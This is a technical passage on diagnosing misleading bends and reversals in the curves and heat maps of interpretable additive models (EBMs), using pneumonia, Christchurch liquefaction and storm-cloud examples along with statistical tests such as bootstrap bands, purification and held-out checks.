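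The asthma term reflects a real pattern in the data, and whether it misleads depends on what the model is used for. Caruana points out that an insurer predicting costs should keep the term, because asthma patients will continue to receive prompt treatment and survive. A hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know the risk without that treatment, and the term lowers the predicted risk when it should raise it.

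Medical statisticians treat these as two different quantities. *Prediction meets causal inference* defines untreated risk as the risk in a hypothetical world where the treatment does not exist. According to *Treatment use in prognostic model research*, a model used to guide treatment should estimate this untreated risk, and will underestimate it if it is built on treated patients and ignores their treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* explains that estimating untreated risk properly requires causal inference methods, ideally with data from randomized trials.

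Even a curve that suits its purpose today may stop doing so once doctors act on it. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models*, a review of models for Covid-19, calls this the prediction paradox, in which the predictions change the treatment and the new treatment makes the predictions wrong. The review also shows that the choice of outcome matters a great deal. If a model counts admission to intensive care as a bad outcome alongside death, it gives high scores to patients whom doctors already gave priority. With that outcome, the asthma term might well have raised the predicted risk.

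Even for a single use of the model, the drop in the PF ratio curve is accurate for a future patient whose ratio nobody measures, provided the software fills in the same average, but misleading for a patient whose measured ratio happens to be 332.

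## When a bend comes from an interaction between two features

In the worked example of hidden treatment, adding treatment as a feature corrected the curve. Adding the missing variable isn't always enough, though. If one feature changes the effect of another, a sum of separate curves cannot represent this, and the best-fitting sum may contain a bend that doesn't apply to anyone in the data.

### A hump that no group has

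Suppose an outcome y equals x in group 0 and −x in group 1, so it rises steadily with x in one group and falls steadily in the other. The feature x takes the values 1, 2 and 3, with equal numbers of cases at each. Group 1 makes up 10% of the cases at x = 1, 10% at x = 2 and 90% at x = 3.

An additive model has to give group 1 the same effect at every x, although the true gap between the groups is −2, −4 and −6 at the three values of x. Least squares weights each gap by p(1−p), where p is group 1's share at that x. This weight is 0.09 at all three values, so the fitted effect is the plain average of the gaps, −4. The curve for x is the average outcome at each x minus the group effect's contribution, −4p, so it equals the average outcome plus 4p.

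| x | Average outcome | Group 1's share | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 | 10% | 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6 | 10% | 1.6 + 0.4 = 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.4 | 90% | −2.4 + 3.6 = 1.2 |

The curve rises and then falls, and more data of the same kind would only make the hump more certain. The model's accuracy is also little help in detecting the problem, because the model explains 95% of the variance in y.

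The hump needs both an interaction and a change in the mix of groups. If group 1 made up 10% of the cases at every x, the curve would be 1.2, 2.0 and 2.8, a straight line. The changing shares would not produce a hump if the gap between the groups were −4 at every x. Tails are a likely place for the mix to change, since extreme values often come from one particular kind of case.

A pairwise term can supply what the additive model gets wrong, which is the outcome minus the prediction in each of the six cells.

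| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Group 1 | 1.8 | 0 | −0.2 |

With this heat map added, every prediction is exact. For example, the prediction for group 0 at x = 3 is 1.2 + 1.8 = 3. But the curve for x hasn't changed, so its plot still shows the hump.

### How the software finds pairs

EBMs look for interactions in the residuals using FAST, a method that Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*. For each pair of features, FAST cuts each feature once, dividing the cases into four quadrants, and predicts the average residual in each quadrant. It tries the possible cuts and scores the pair by how much the best ones reduce the squared error. In the example, the best cut on x falls between 2 and 3. The quadrant averages are −0.1 and 1.8 for group 0, and 0.9 and −0.2 for group 1. Predicting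 these averages removes 75% of the remaining squared error.

The ranking's accuracy depends on the data. In simulations with 10 features and a million cases, Lou and colleagues found that FAST usually ranked every true interaction above every false one. With 100 features, which form 4,950 pairs, it needed at least a million cases to reach an average precision of 0.7, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Correlated features also produce false pairs. If the first feature interacts with the second and a third closely follows the first, the second and third will look like an interacting pair too. In one test, the weight of such a false pair shrank quickly when the model fitted it alongside the true one.

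Adding pairwise interactions reduces error much more on some datasets than on others. In the same study, it cut the error rate from 17.8% to 8.6% for recognizing printed letters, but only from 5.1% to 4.8% for detecting spam.

A specialist who suspects that an interaction causes a bend can search for it directly. InterpretML's *Custom Interactions* gives code that fits a model with only single-feature curves, then ranks all feature pairs on the residuals. The code calls *measure_interactions*, which returns a strength for each pair, so a strong partner for the feature with the odd curve is easy to spot. A low rank is less informative because the ranking divides each pair's values into four quadrants. In *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework*, Hu, Nair and colleagues (2023) consider this too crude and instead use small trees that fit a curve in one feature within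 ranges of the other.

### Several ways to divide the same effect

The example's hump isn't the only possible curve for x. Each row of this table gives exactly the same predictions, with an intercept of 0.

| How the effect is divided | Curve at x = 1, 2, 3 | Effect of group 0, group 1 | Heat map, group 0 | Heat map, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each cell counts by its number of cases | −0.27, 0.53, −0.27 | 1.47, −2.53 | −0.2, 0, 1.8 | 1.8, 0, −0.2 |
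| All six cells count equally | 0, 0, 0 | 2, −2 | −1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, −1 |
| The curve follows group 0 | −1, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 0, −2, −4 |

The curve is a hump, a flat line or a rising line, depending on how much of the effect is in the heat map. Centring doesn't determine which, because every term in the first and last rows averages zero over the cases and the curves still differ. Hsiao and colleagues write that centring gives each term a single possible set of scores, which is true of a model with only single-feature curves (unless features duplicate one another) but not of this one.

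Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) propose a stricter rule in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*. The functional ANOVA, which splits a function into single-feature parts, pairwise parts and so on, requires every row and column of a heat map to have a weighted average of zero, so that the heat map holds only what the curves cannot express. The last row of the table breaks this rule because the heat map's values for group 0 average 2.

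To apply the rule to a finished model, the team's algorithm subtracts each row's average from that row of the heat map and adds it to the matching curve. It then does the same with the columns. This may make the row averages nonzero again, so the algorithm repeats both steps until all the averages are zero. The model's predictions stay the same throughout. InterpretML's *purify* carries out these steps, given the heat map's scores and a weight for each cell.

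The rule still requires a choice of weights, and the shape of the curve depends on that choice. The first two rows of the table both satisfy the rule, but the curve weighted by actual case counts has a hump where the equally weighted curve is flat. Lengerich and colleagues argue that the correct weights are the true distribution of the features, which analysts can only estimate. By that standard the curve with the hump is correct. It is the best single curve for a population in which group 1 dominates at x = 3, though it doesn't show what happens to any one case when x changes.

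The same thing happens with real data. In a model of deaths in intensive care, purification left the age curve almost unchanged. The curve for blood urea nitrogen, which takes part in many interactions, changed considerably, and its shape near 50 depended on the choice of weights. The model fits its curves before its pairwise terms, but that order doesn't guarantee that effects belonging to the curves stay out of the heat maps. Some of the purified curves were also rougher than the originals, because they took on roughness that had been in the pairwise terms, where it is harder to see.

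A heat map can outweigh a curve, so specialists should not judge the curve in isolation. In the Christchurch model, the curve for distance to the river peaks at 1.61 about 0.1 km from the water, as engineers would expect. But at one site 0.09 km from the river, the heat map for distance and shaking contributed −3.7, more than enough to cancel the curve's contribution. It is safer to judge the sum of the curve and a slice of each heat map that includes the feature, taken at a stated value of the other feature.

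### When the two features rise together

An interaction can also bend a curve when the data has no distinct groups. Suppose the outcome is the product x₁x₂. For any fixed x₂, the effect of x₁ is a straight line. But if the two features are nearly equal in every case, the product is nearly x₁², and an additive model will show a U-shape.

In one simulation in *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026), two features affected the outcome only through their product. An additive method still performed well when the features' correlation was 0.5 or 0.9, because a squared term in one feature could stand in for the product.

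Hu and colleagues point out that curves fitted first absorb part of the interaction, which leaves the pairwise term, shown in the heat map, too weak. *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (2022) works through the extreme case, in which x₁ and x₂ are identical. If each curve gets the full average trend, x², the two curves together count it twice, so the heat map has to be −x₁x₂, the opposite of the true effect.

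A curved effect can also be mistaken for an interaction. According to *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008), a model can represent a curved effect of one feature equally well through interactions among others that are highly correlated with it. In simulations with two related features, *On the Ambiguity of Interaction and Nonlinear Main Effects* (2015) finds that a model without enough curvature shows interactions that do not exist. Fitting splines (flexible curves) first and then testing their residuals for interactions eliminated these false findings. A true interaction was still detectable, but weaker, because the splines had absorbed some of it.

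An EBM fits its curves before its heat maps, so an effect that either could capture tends to appear as a bend in a curve. When two features are closely related, a bend in either one's curve could reflect curvature in that feature's own effect or an interaction between the two, and the data may contain too few cases where the features differ to tell which.

### Fewer than six cases per cell

Data are much sparser in a heat map than along a curve. The Christchurch model divides each pair of features into a 30-by-30 grid of 900 cells. The training set has about 5,100 sites, so a cell holds 5.7 on average. At the overall rate of spreading, the standard error of the log-odds in such a cell is about 0.85, compared with 0.16 for a whole row of 170 sites.

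The average also doesn't show how unevenly the sites are spread across the cells. Sites near the river tend to be low-lying, and related features like these concentrate the sites in some cells and leave many others empty. If the two features were unrelated, nearly every cell would contain at least one site. At InterpretML's current default of 64 bins per feature, the same sites would be spread over 4,096 cells, and about 29% of those would be empty even if the features were unrelated.

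The plot shows a colour even for an empty cell. The trees for a pair of features cut the grid into a few rectangles and give each one a value, so an empty cell takes its value from cases elsewhere in the same rectangles. Lengerich and colleagues trained boosted trees on California house prices, and the heat map for latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed these high values, which came from the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco.

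Empty cells also make the choice of weights more important. Weighting by the number of cases gives empty cells no influence on the purified curves, whereas equal weights give their borrowed values as much influence as the values in cells full of data.

### The corner of shallow groundwater and strong shaking

Hsiao and colleagues found an implausible patch in one corner of the heat map for groundwater depth and shaking. Where the water is less than 1.2 m down and the shaking exceeds 0.51 g, the pairwise term contributes −0.7, which halves the odds of spreading. Engineers would expect these to be the most dangerous conditions on the map. Only two of the 35 training sites in this corner spread.

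Two in 35 is far below the overall rate of 42%, but the pairwise term should reflect only what the curves have not already explained, and the shaking curve is already strongly negative above 0.51 g. In the team's 2024 study, only about 17% of the most strongly shaken training sites had spread. At that rate, 35 independent sites would include about six that spread, with a 5% chance of two or fewer. If the sites formed five patches of seven with a correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier calculation for shallow groundwater, the chance would be about 26%.

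So the 35 sites are weak evidence that shallow water and strong shaking interact. The low rate of spreading under strong shaking is much better supported, and it accounts for most of what happened at those sites. Some of the 35 may also be among the 21 sites with water less than 0.7 m down. If so, the dip in the groundwater curve and the patch in the heat map are partly based on the same evidence.

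The grid is also too coarse to isolate the shallowest sites. If each groundwater bin holds about 170 training sites, the 21 shallowest share a bin with many deeper ones, so the heat map cannot correct the curve for those 21 alone.

The most important term in the model is the heat map for elevation and shaking, which moves the score by 0.78 on average, compared with 0.53 for the curve for shaking alone. This worries the team, because nobody knows exactly what elevation represents at these sites.

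### Two heat maps from the storm-cloud model

Some pairwise terms do have a clear meaning. In the model of overshooting tops by Mitchell and colleagues, the heat map for brightness and texture gives positive scores to dark but highly textured pixels, which looks odd because the brightness curve lowers the score of dark pixels. The team coloured in these pixels on satellite images, as they had done for the spike in the brightness curve, and this time they found shadows cast by overshooting tops. The pairwise term offsets part of the reduction from the brightness curve.

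The heat map for brightness and temperature does something similar for dark, cold pixels. In a scene from 17 June 2024, much of an overshooting top lay in shadow, and the model detected it partly because of this term. Both heat maps are imperfect guides because other dark regions on a cloud top can get the same high scores.

The team could not physically explain the heat map for texture and temperature, which is negative almost everywhere except for smooth, warm pixels. They suspect it only corrects the single-feature curves.

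The way the team built the texture feature supports this suspicion. They set texture to zero wherever the temperature was above 250 K, so no pixel can be both warm and textured. That region of the heat map therefore contains no data, and its colours must come from neighbouring cells. Purifying the interaction term would show how much of the rest of the heat map belongs in the single-feature curves. If nearly all of it moved there, little would remain in the interaction for specialists to interpret.

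The two cases also differ in how anyone could check them. A person can check a claim about dark, textured pixels by finding those pixels in an image and looking for a shadow, but "negative almost everywhere" doesn't identify any particular places to look.

### Checking curves within subgroups

The most direct check is to divide the cases by the second feature and refit the curve in each group. In the example, group 0 alone gives 1, 2 and 3, and group 1 alone gives −1, −2 and −3, so neither curve has the hump. If a bend remains in every group, the second feature doesn't explain it, though another might.

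Splitting the data by the second feature leaves even fewer cases where data were already sparse. With 300 cases at each value of x, the curve for group 1 would be based on 30 cases at x = 1. An analyst who refitted the Christchurch groundwater curve for strong shaking alone would have 35 sites below 1.2 m. A tail usually has enough data for at most two or three broad levels of the second feature, and each refitted curve needs its own sample counts and confidence band. Plotting the mix of second-feature values against the first feature also helps, because a hump like the one in the example can appear only if that mix changes.

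Individual conditional expectation plots do not require dividing the data. The analyst takes one case, changes a single feature step by step while holding the others fixed, and plots the model's prediction at each step. Repeating this for many cases gives one line for each case, and lines that cross or fan out indicate an interaction.

These lines describe the model, not the data. For an additive model without pairwise terms, they are always parallel on the scale of the score. In the example, the plot would show the same hump for both groups, four units apart, which would seem to confirm the hump. The check works only with a model that can represent the interaction, such as an EBM with the relevant pair or ordinary boosted trees.

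The lines can also pass through combinations that never occur. For example, raising the temperature of a textured storm-cloud pixel past 250 K while holding its texture fixed creates a pixel that the team's processing rules out, yet the model still scores it. The average of the lines, called partial dependence, has the same weakness, and Lou and colleagues warn that methods based on it may report false interactions where data are sparse. Drawing each line only over values found among similar cases avoids most of these unrealistic combinations.

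Hsiao and colleagues used SHAP as another way to combine a feature's curve with its pairwise terms. SHAP divides each prediction among the features, giving each one its own contribution plus a share of its interactions. Strong shaking still often lowered the predicted risk in the EBM, as well as in a random forest and boosted trees, which can both combine several features freely. The reversal in the shaking curve is therefore unlikely to come just from how the EBM divides effects between curves and heat maps.

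## Tests that separate a data artefact from a real effect

The EBM, the random forest and the boosted trees agree about strong shaking. This rules out a quirk of the EBM, but the cause could still be chance, how the data were recorded, or omitted variables. Other tests can also exclude only some causes, so an analyst usually needs several. It makes sense to start with the checks that take minutes and leave those that may take years until last.

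### Counting cases, events and groups

InterpretML stores the total sample weight of every bin, which is the number of cases unless the user has weighted them. The analyst adds up these weights on each side of the bend, because the side with less data limits how reliable the comparison can be.

With rare outcomes, the number of events matters more than the number of cases. The Münster model requires at least 200 stays per bin, but at its outcome rate of 5.7%, a bin of 200 stays holds only about 11 returns or deaths. Chance alone would often put that number anywhere between 5 and 18. The analyst should also count how many separate places, hospitals or days the cases come from, since 21 neighbouring sites may provide only as much information as five independent ones.

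When there are many cases on both sides, the standard-error formula from earlier can rule out chance, but no other explanation. Having few cases doesn't rule out any explanation, including a real effect, which can also show up in 20 cases.

### What a confidence band measures

For each bin, the software stores the standard deviation of the curve's height across repeated fits, so a wide band means the curve depends heavily on which cases happened to be in the training set.

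A narrow band is much harder to interpret. Each fit trains on a random 85% of the cases, so any two fits share most of their data and tend to agree. If a bin's height were simply an average of its cases, the spread between fits would be

spread between fits ≈ standard error × √((1 − q)/q)

where q is the share of cases in each fit. With q at 0.85, the spread is only 0.42 of the standard error. A band of one standard deviation either side would then contain the true height about a third of the time. Even a band of 1.96 standard deviations, which looks like a 95% interval, would contain it only about 59% of the time.

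This can make an uncertain drop look solid. Suppose again that 6 of the last 20 cases have a yes outcome, next to a long stretch where half do. A curve that follows the cases exactly drops by 0.85 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.49. The proper 95% interval for the change in log-odds runs from −1.80 to +0.11, so the data are consistent with no drop. However, the spread between the software's fits would be about 0.21, and the plotted band would run from −1.05 to −0.64.

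An ordinary bootstrap draws as many cases as the dataset holds, with replacement, so some cases appear several times and others not at all. The spread of the estimates across these resamples is close to the full standard error. InterpretML users can run an ordinary bootstrap by supplying their own counts of how often each case appears in each fit.

Even the ordinary bootstrap can understate uncertainty in a tail, because every resample draws on the same few cases. If none of the 20 cases in the tail had a yes outcome, no resample would contain one there either. The fits would be nearly identical, and the bootstrap band would be narrowest where the data are sparsest. Yet a true rate of 14% would produce no yes outcomes in 20 cases about 5% of the time.

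The shallow-groundwater sites in Christchurch come close to this. Only 2 of the 21 sites spread, and a typical subsample contains about 18 of the 21, so at most about 11% of those spread. Drawing different subsamples will not produce the 60% that an engineer might expect.

No form of resampling detects bias, meaning an error that all the fits share. If the dataset lacks soil type, or if someone filled in missing values with the average, every resample has the same problem. Where there are no cases, as in the gap in the pneumonia model's heart-rate curve, each fit fills the gap with a level taken from the neighbouring bins, so the band can be misleadingly narrow there.

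It is better to measure a reversal within each fit, by subtracting the height at the peak from the height in the tail, than to compare two bands by eye. The errors at the two points may be related, so overlapping bands don't show that the drop is unreliable. The stored scores of the individual fits make this easy, although the default number of fits is too small for a percentile interval. If cases from the same patch or hospital resemble one another, it is also better to resample whole patches or hospitals, because resampling single cases treats them as independent.

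### Intervals from averaged trees

Fang and colleagues replace the resampling with a formula, which works because they average the trees instead of summing them. After tree number b, the curve becomes

new curve = ((b − 1)/b) × old curve + (λ/b) × new tree

where λ is the learning rate. A single bin whose average outcome is 1 shows what happens with λ set to 1. The first tree predicts 1, and so does the curve. Nothing is left to explain, so the second tree predicts 0 and the average falls to 0.5. The third tree finds a residual of 0.5 and predicts that, which leaves the average at 0.5, where it stays. The curve has settled at half the right height, and multiplying by (1 + λ)/λ, here 2, corrects it. (A second variant, which ignores a feature's own earlier trees when fitting a new one, avoids the shrinkage.)

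Because the process settles down, the final height at any point is a weighted sum of the training outcomes, with weights rᵢ that can be calculated. If the noise in each outcome is independent and has standard deviation σ, the 95% interval, after any rescaling, is

height ± 1.96 × σ × √(Σ rᵢ²)

When the height is roughly an average of m cases, each weight is 1/m and the square root is 1/√m. The interval is then ±0.44σ for 20 cases and ±0.044σ for 2,000. Because the noise level is estimated from the whole dataset, the interval doesn't shrink to almost nothing when 20 outcomes happen to agree, as it would with resampling.

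The formula can also give an interval for how far the curve might move if someone refitted the model to a second dataset of the same size. That interval is √2 times as wide, because both curves contain error.

The proof needs assumptions that fit badly with thin tails:

- The features' density never falls towards zero, so there are no regions where cases peter out.
- The smallest leaf grows almost as fast as n^(2/3). For the 5,100 Christchurch training sites that number is about 300, although the theory fixes the rate of growth and not the exact size. A leaf of 21 sites is a long way from this.
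- The noise is equally large everywhere. Yes-or-no outcomes break this rule, and Fang and colleagues leave them to future work.
- The outcome is a sum of single-feature curves with limited steepness, and the features do not overlap too much.
- The cut points of a tree don't depend on the outcomes that set its leaf values. In practice the method tends to work well without this.

In simulations with 1,000 cases and between 5 and 20 features, the second variant's 95% intervals covered 94.5% to 95.1% of the values they were meant to contain. Intervals from 250 bootstrap refits of an ordinary EBM covered only 29% to 51%. The second variant's intervals were five to seven times as wide.

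The bootstrap probably performs better than that. The ordinary EBM's mean squared error rose from 0.264 with 5 features to 0.340 with 20, in nearly equal steps. Extending the line back to zero features leaves about 0.24, which looks like noise in the outcomes. So the simulations seem to have checked the intervals against noisy outcomes, and even a perfect band for the underlying function would often miss those. With that noise removed, the same figures imply that the bootstrap bands covered the function a little under 80% of the time, which is still short of 95%.

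The coverage figures are also averages, so if every interval failed in a tail with 1% of the cases, overall coverage would fall by only about one percentage point. The method is an improvement for the well-populated part of a curve with a continuous outcome, but neither the theory nor these averages show that it works where most reversals occur.

### Two statistics for suspicious shapes

In their study of treatment thresholds, Lengerich and colleagues automated the search for odd shapes, using one statistic to find sudden jumps and another to find changes of direction.

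To test for a jump at a cut point, they replace the curve between the neighbouring cut points with a straight line, leave the rest alone, and compare how well the two versions fit:

T = log P(outcomes | stepped curve) − log P(outcomes | straightened curve)

A positive T favours the jump. Suppose a curve jumps from −0.4 to +0.4, and 100 patients lie just below the cut and 100 just above it, where the straight line is close to zero. If 40 of the first group and 60 of the second die, T is 4.0, so the outcomes are about 56 times as probable under the jump as under the line. With 10 patients on each side and the same death rates, T is 0.4 and the ratio is 1.5. Unlike a visual check of the curve, T takes account of the number of cases.

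However, T is biased towards the jump, because training fitted the step to these same outcomes. Computing T on held-out cases removes this bias. Searching hundreds of cut points will also produce some large values of T by chance.

The paper then simplifies T into a signed sum of differences between the logarithms of the two curves. This drops a term of the logistic log-likelihood, log(1 + eˢ) for a score s, that doesn't cancel. Computing the two log-likelihoods directly avoids this error.

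The second statistic starts from the slope at each cut point, where y is the curve's height and t the position of the cut. The printed formula is

slope at j = (yⱼ₊₁ − yⱼ − 1) / (tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ₋₁)

This formula can't be what the team meant. For a flat curve with cuts one unit apart, it gives a slope of −0.5, and it gives a negative slope whenever the rise between neighbouring heights is less than 1, so nearly every curve would appear to fall from end to end. The denominator spans two intervals, so the numerator should be yⱼ₊₁ − yⱼ₋₁, and the "−1" evidently belongs in the subscript. With that correction, heights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 give a slope of +0.1.

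The method then keeps only the signs of the non-zero slopes and uses change-point detection to look for a place where the mix of signs changes. For example, the signs might be + + − + + + − − − −. If plus and minus were equally likely throughout, this exact sequence would have a probability of 1 in 1,024. If the first six signs each had a 5 in 6 chance of being plus and the last four were always minus, the probability would be about 1 in 15, or 69 times as high. A proper analysis reduces that ratio because the change point and the probabilities were chosen after seeing the signs.

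Using signs keeps one huge spike from dominating the result, but a fall of 0.001 then counts as much as a fall of 1, and four bins of five patients count as much as four bins of 500. Lengerich and colleagues use the bootstrap to attach confidence intervals to both statistics. This recovers some of the information that signs discard, but the bootstrap has weaknesses in tails.

Both statistics are designed to detect patterns like the fall in risk above a sodium level of 150, but neither identifies the cause, which could be treatment, a recording habit or biology.

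### Refits with other seeds, bins and algorithms

Rerunning an EBM with a new random seed is a very weak test of whether a reversal is real, although many analysts are reassured when the reversal persists. InterpretML fixes the seed by default, so rerunning the model without changing it gives an identical curve. A new seed changes which cases each fit leaves out, but the plotted curve is already an average of many fits. With 16 fits, the default in some versions of the software, the curve typically moves by only about 0.42/√16, or roughly 0.1, standard errors, so a pattern that is pure noise will survive almost unchanged.

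Changing the bins is a stronger test. If the reversal disappears when the analyst merges a few bins or shifts the cuts slightly, its shape depended on the fitting. A drop that stays at the same feature value under every reasonable set of cuts is in the data, though it may still be a chance pattern.

Fitting a different algorithm is even more informative, provided it treats sparse data differently. In the tests by Hsiao and colleagues, the random forest was 82% accurate, the boosted trees 84% and the EBM 80%. All three are built from trees and share features such as flat tails, so their agreement about strong shaking is weaker evidence than agreement with a spline would be. The comparison also can't separate the effect of sparse data from that of the missing soil type, because every model used the same sites without that variable. Kumar nevertheless treats these results as evidence that tree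 ensembles learn non-physical relationships from sparse data.

Lengerich and colleagues report that the low risks for asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain in the pneumonia data hardly depend on the type of model or algorithm. This is good evidence against a fitting artefact. It does not show whether better care explains the low risks, because all the algorithms learned from patients who had received that care.

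### Searching all the good models

Trying three or four algorithms shows only a few of the possible curves. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* instead describes the Rashomon set, which contains every additive model whose loss is close to the best achievable. The paper mostly uses a margin of 1%, and its loss includes small penalties for large contributions and for the number of steps.

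Once the bins are fixed, an additive model for a yes-or-no outcome is a logistic regression with one weight per bin, and its loss is bowl-shaped. Near the minimum, the set of weights whose loss is below a given limit is close to an ellipsoid. The ellipsoid is short in directions where the data constrain the weights tightly and long where they don't, so a bin with few cases produces a long axis. The method starts with the curvature of the loss at its minimum and adjusts the ellipsoid until it is as large as possible while staying almost entirely inside the actual set.

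A solver can test a reversal directly by searching the ellipsoid of good models for one whose curve never turns the wrong way. If none exists, every good model contains the reversal, so it is needed to fit the data well. In a diabetes dataset, for instance, the curve for blood pressure fell overall but jumped upwards at about 60. The solver took 0.04 seconds to find a good model whose curve only falls, so the jump is not needed to fit the data well.

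The paper also examines the dip in the PF ratio curve, near 330, by drawing 10,000 models from the ellipsoid. The curve drops at that point in 7,012 of them and jumps up in some of the others. The bin holds 0.012% of the samples, about three people if the dataset is the version with 24,508 patients, so its height barely affects the loss. This seems to conflict with the account by Chen and colleagues, in which the dip contains the filled-in values of about 60% of patients. The bin may be a narrow one next to the filled-in value, or the two studies may have prepared the data differently.

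The draws give every model in the ellipsoid equal weight, whether it fits best or only just qualifies, and a different margin would give a different share. The count of 7,012 is therefore not a 70% probability that the dip is real.

A margin of 1% also allows large changes in a curve's tails. Replacing the dip in the Christchurch groundwater curve with a 60% risk raises the average loss by only 0.0023, as calculated earlier. A model with 80% accuracy probably has an average loss of about 0.4, so the margin would be 0.004 and a model without the dip would qualify. But over 5,100 training sites, 0.0023 adds up to almost 12 units of log-likelihood. If the sites were independent, their outcomes would be more than 100,000 times as probable with the dip as without it.

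Agreement among all the models in the set is strong evidence that a reversal is in the data, but disagreement may mean only that the tail has few observations. A fairer test of a single bin could set the margin to match an ordinary 95% interval, which allows the total log-likelihood to fall by 1.92 units. In Christchurch, that is about 0.1% of the loss.

The search still covers a wider range of models than resampling does. In the paper, an alternative ellipsoid built from models trained on many subsets of the data matched the true set poorly, partly because those models were too similar to one another. But all the models in the set use the same features and records, so even if every one of them contains a reversal, treatment or an omitted variable could be the cause.

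### Held-out data

An unbiased test of a reversal in a response curve needs held-out cases that nobody used to choose the model or find the reversal. The cases that first showed it would bias the test, because a search through many curves will usually find some odd stretches by chance.

Overall accuracy is the wrong measure because the tail of a curve hardly affects it. A better test uses only the held-out cases in the suspicious region and compares the fitted curve's predictions with those of a version without the reversal. Suppose the true rate there is 30%, as the fitted curve predicts, and the alternative predicts 50%. Each case then adds, on average, 0.082 units of log-likelihood in favour of the fitted curve, so the expected evidence reaches odds of 20 to 1 after about 36 cases. With four or five cases, about as many as the Christchurch validation set has below 0.7 m, the odds would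 be about 1.4 to 1.

Cross-validation makes better use of the few cases in a sparse tail. The analyst splits the data into, say, five parts and holds out each in turn, so every case is tested once. In Christchurch, this would test the model on about 30 shallow sites instead of four or five.

### Random and blocked hold-outs

If Hsiao and colleagues split the Christchurch sites at random, their test set is a fair check for chance and overfitting, but it can't reveal a pattern specific to one place or event.

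Suppose two hospitals each have 100 patients with a very high value on some blood test. At the first, which treats such patients early, 10% die, compared with 40% at the second. A random split mixes the hospitals, so about 25% of these patients die in both the training set and the test set, and the curve passes the test. If an analyst instead trains the model on the second hospital alone and tests it on the first, it will predict a death rate of 40% when the actual rate is 10%.

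The same thing happens when the whole tail comes from one site. The curve's height there is the general effect plus that site's own deviation, u. Randomly held-out cases from the same site share u, so comparing the curve with them doesn't reveal it. At a new site with deviation v, the curve is wrong by v − u. If site deviations have a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, the typical error is √2 × 0.5, or 0.71, which roughly doubles or halves the odds.

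A blocked hold-out removes a whole place, hospital or year. Holding out hospitals can reveal local treatment and recording habits, and holding out the latest year can reveal changes such as Münster's new clotting procedure. InterpretML lets users specify which cases each repeated fit trains on, validates on or ignores, so the fits can leave out entire hospitals. The band will then widen where the pattern differs between hospitals.

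Blocking is hard to interpret when one block contains the entire tail. Holding out that block leaves the model with no tail data to learn from, so a poor score shows only that data were missing, though the analyst does learn that the tail depends on a single block. The effects of location and a feature can also be hard to separate. Within one earthquake, the strength of shaking varies with location, so removing a district may also remove a whole range of shaking strengths.

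No split of the Christchurch data can show whether a pattern is specific to the 2011 earthquake, because all 7,291 sites experienced that earthquake.

### Another dataset

For that, the analyst needs data from a second earthquake or a second hospital system. The most informative approach is to fit the same kind of model to the new data and compare the curves. Each curve is centred on its own cases, so the analyst should compare the size of the drop, not the height of the tail.

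A reversal that reappears in independent data is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it is probably not one institution's recording error. Finding it again in successive versions of one hospital system's database, such as MIMIC, is weaker evidence, and the versions may share patients.

Risk curves from truly separate hospitals can agree because the hospitals treat patients in similar ways. Lengerich and colleagues point out that two widely used severity scores, APACHE II and SOFA, have a cut-off at a creatinine level of 3.5 mg/dL. If doctors in many hospitals step up treatment near that level, the risk curve may peak there in all of them. The agreement would then reflect uniform medical practice, and the risk without treatment could still keep rising with creatinine.

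A reversal that does not reappear at a new hospital is harder to interpret. The original may have been noise, but the new hospital may also treat different kinds of patients, use different instruments or have too few extreme cases to show the reversal.

### Looking up the cases

Once the analyst has some idea whether the reversal is in the data, the cases themselves may show how it got there. It is most useful to look for what they share besides their extreme value, such as a date, a ward, a device, a drug, a patch of ground, or one identical measurement repeated thousands of times. Both earlier examples, the clotting tests in Münster and the dark pixels in the storm-cloud images, depended on a check like this.

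Cases outside the stretch of the curve being examined need the same attention. If 80% of the patients beyond a peak received dialysis, that figure is hard to interpret without the share before the peak.

An analyst who suspects that filled-in values caused a dip in the curve can restore the blanks and retrain the model. InterpretML gives missing values a separate bin by default. If the dip disappears from the curve and appears instead as the missing bin's contribution, the filled-in values caused it.

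Comparing groups of people can also help separate an artefact from a real effect. In the pneumonia data, the risk linked to blood urea nitrogen changes more sharply at 40 mg/dL in men than in women, whose risk rises continuously from 30 to 50. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that doctors followed a treatment threshold more strictly for men. That is possible, but physical differences between men and women could also explain the contrast, so researchers would still need to check the treatment records.

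A good explanation makes a further prediction that could fail, such as that the 21 shallow sites lie on clay.

### New measurements

Some causes can't be identified from the existing records, so testing for them requires new data. Measuring the suspected variable for cases already in the dataset is often the cheapest option. For example, soil borings at the shallow Christchurch sites would show whether they lie on clay, without the need for another earthquake. If adding the new variable to the model removes the reversal, this supports the omitted-variable explanation, as long as the variable differs among cases with similar values of the original feature.

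Deliberately collecting new cases in the tail is also far more efficient than enlarging the whole dataset. Ten new sites with shallow groundwater, in ten separate places, could largely settle whether the true rate of spreading is 60% or 10%. The chance that two or fewer of the ten would spread is about 1% if the true rate is 60%, and 93% if it is 10%. Another 5,000 sites chosen at random would add only about 20 shallow ones, possibly on the same few patches.

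The strongest test of whether treatment explains a curve's shape is to vary the treatment deliberately, ideally at random, among patients with similar values. This is often impossible for ethical reasons. For example, doctors won't withhold dialysis just to see how the curve would change. But they may be able to test the effect of offering it to patients just below the usual threshold.

### What to expect from each test

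The table shows the usual result for each cause. A reversal can have several causes at once, and a thin tail may give clear results only in the last two rows.

| Test | Chance | Fitting method | Recording | Treatment or omitted variable | Interaction | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and events | Few | Usually few | Any number, often at one value | Any number | Any number, but the mix of cases shifts | Any number |
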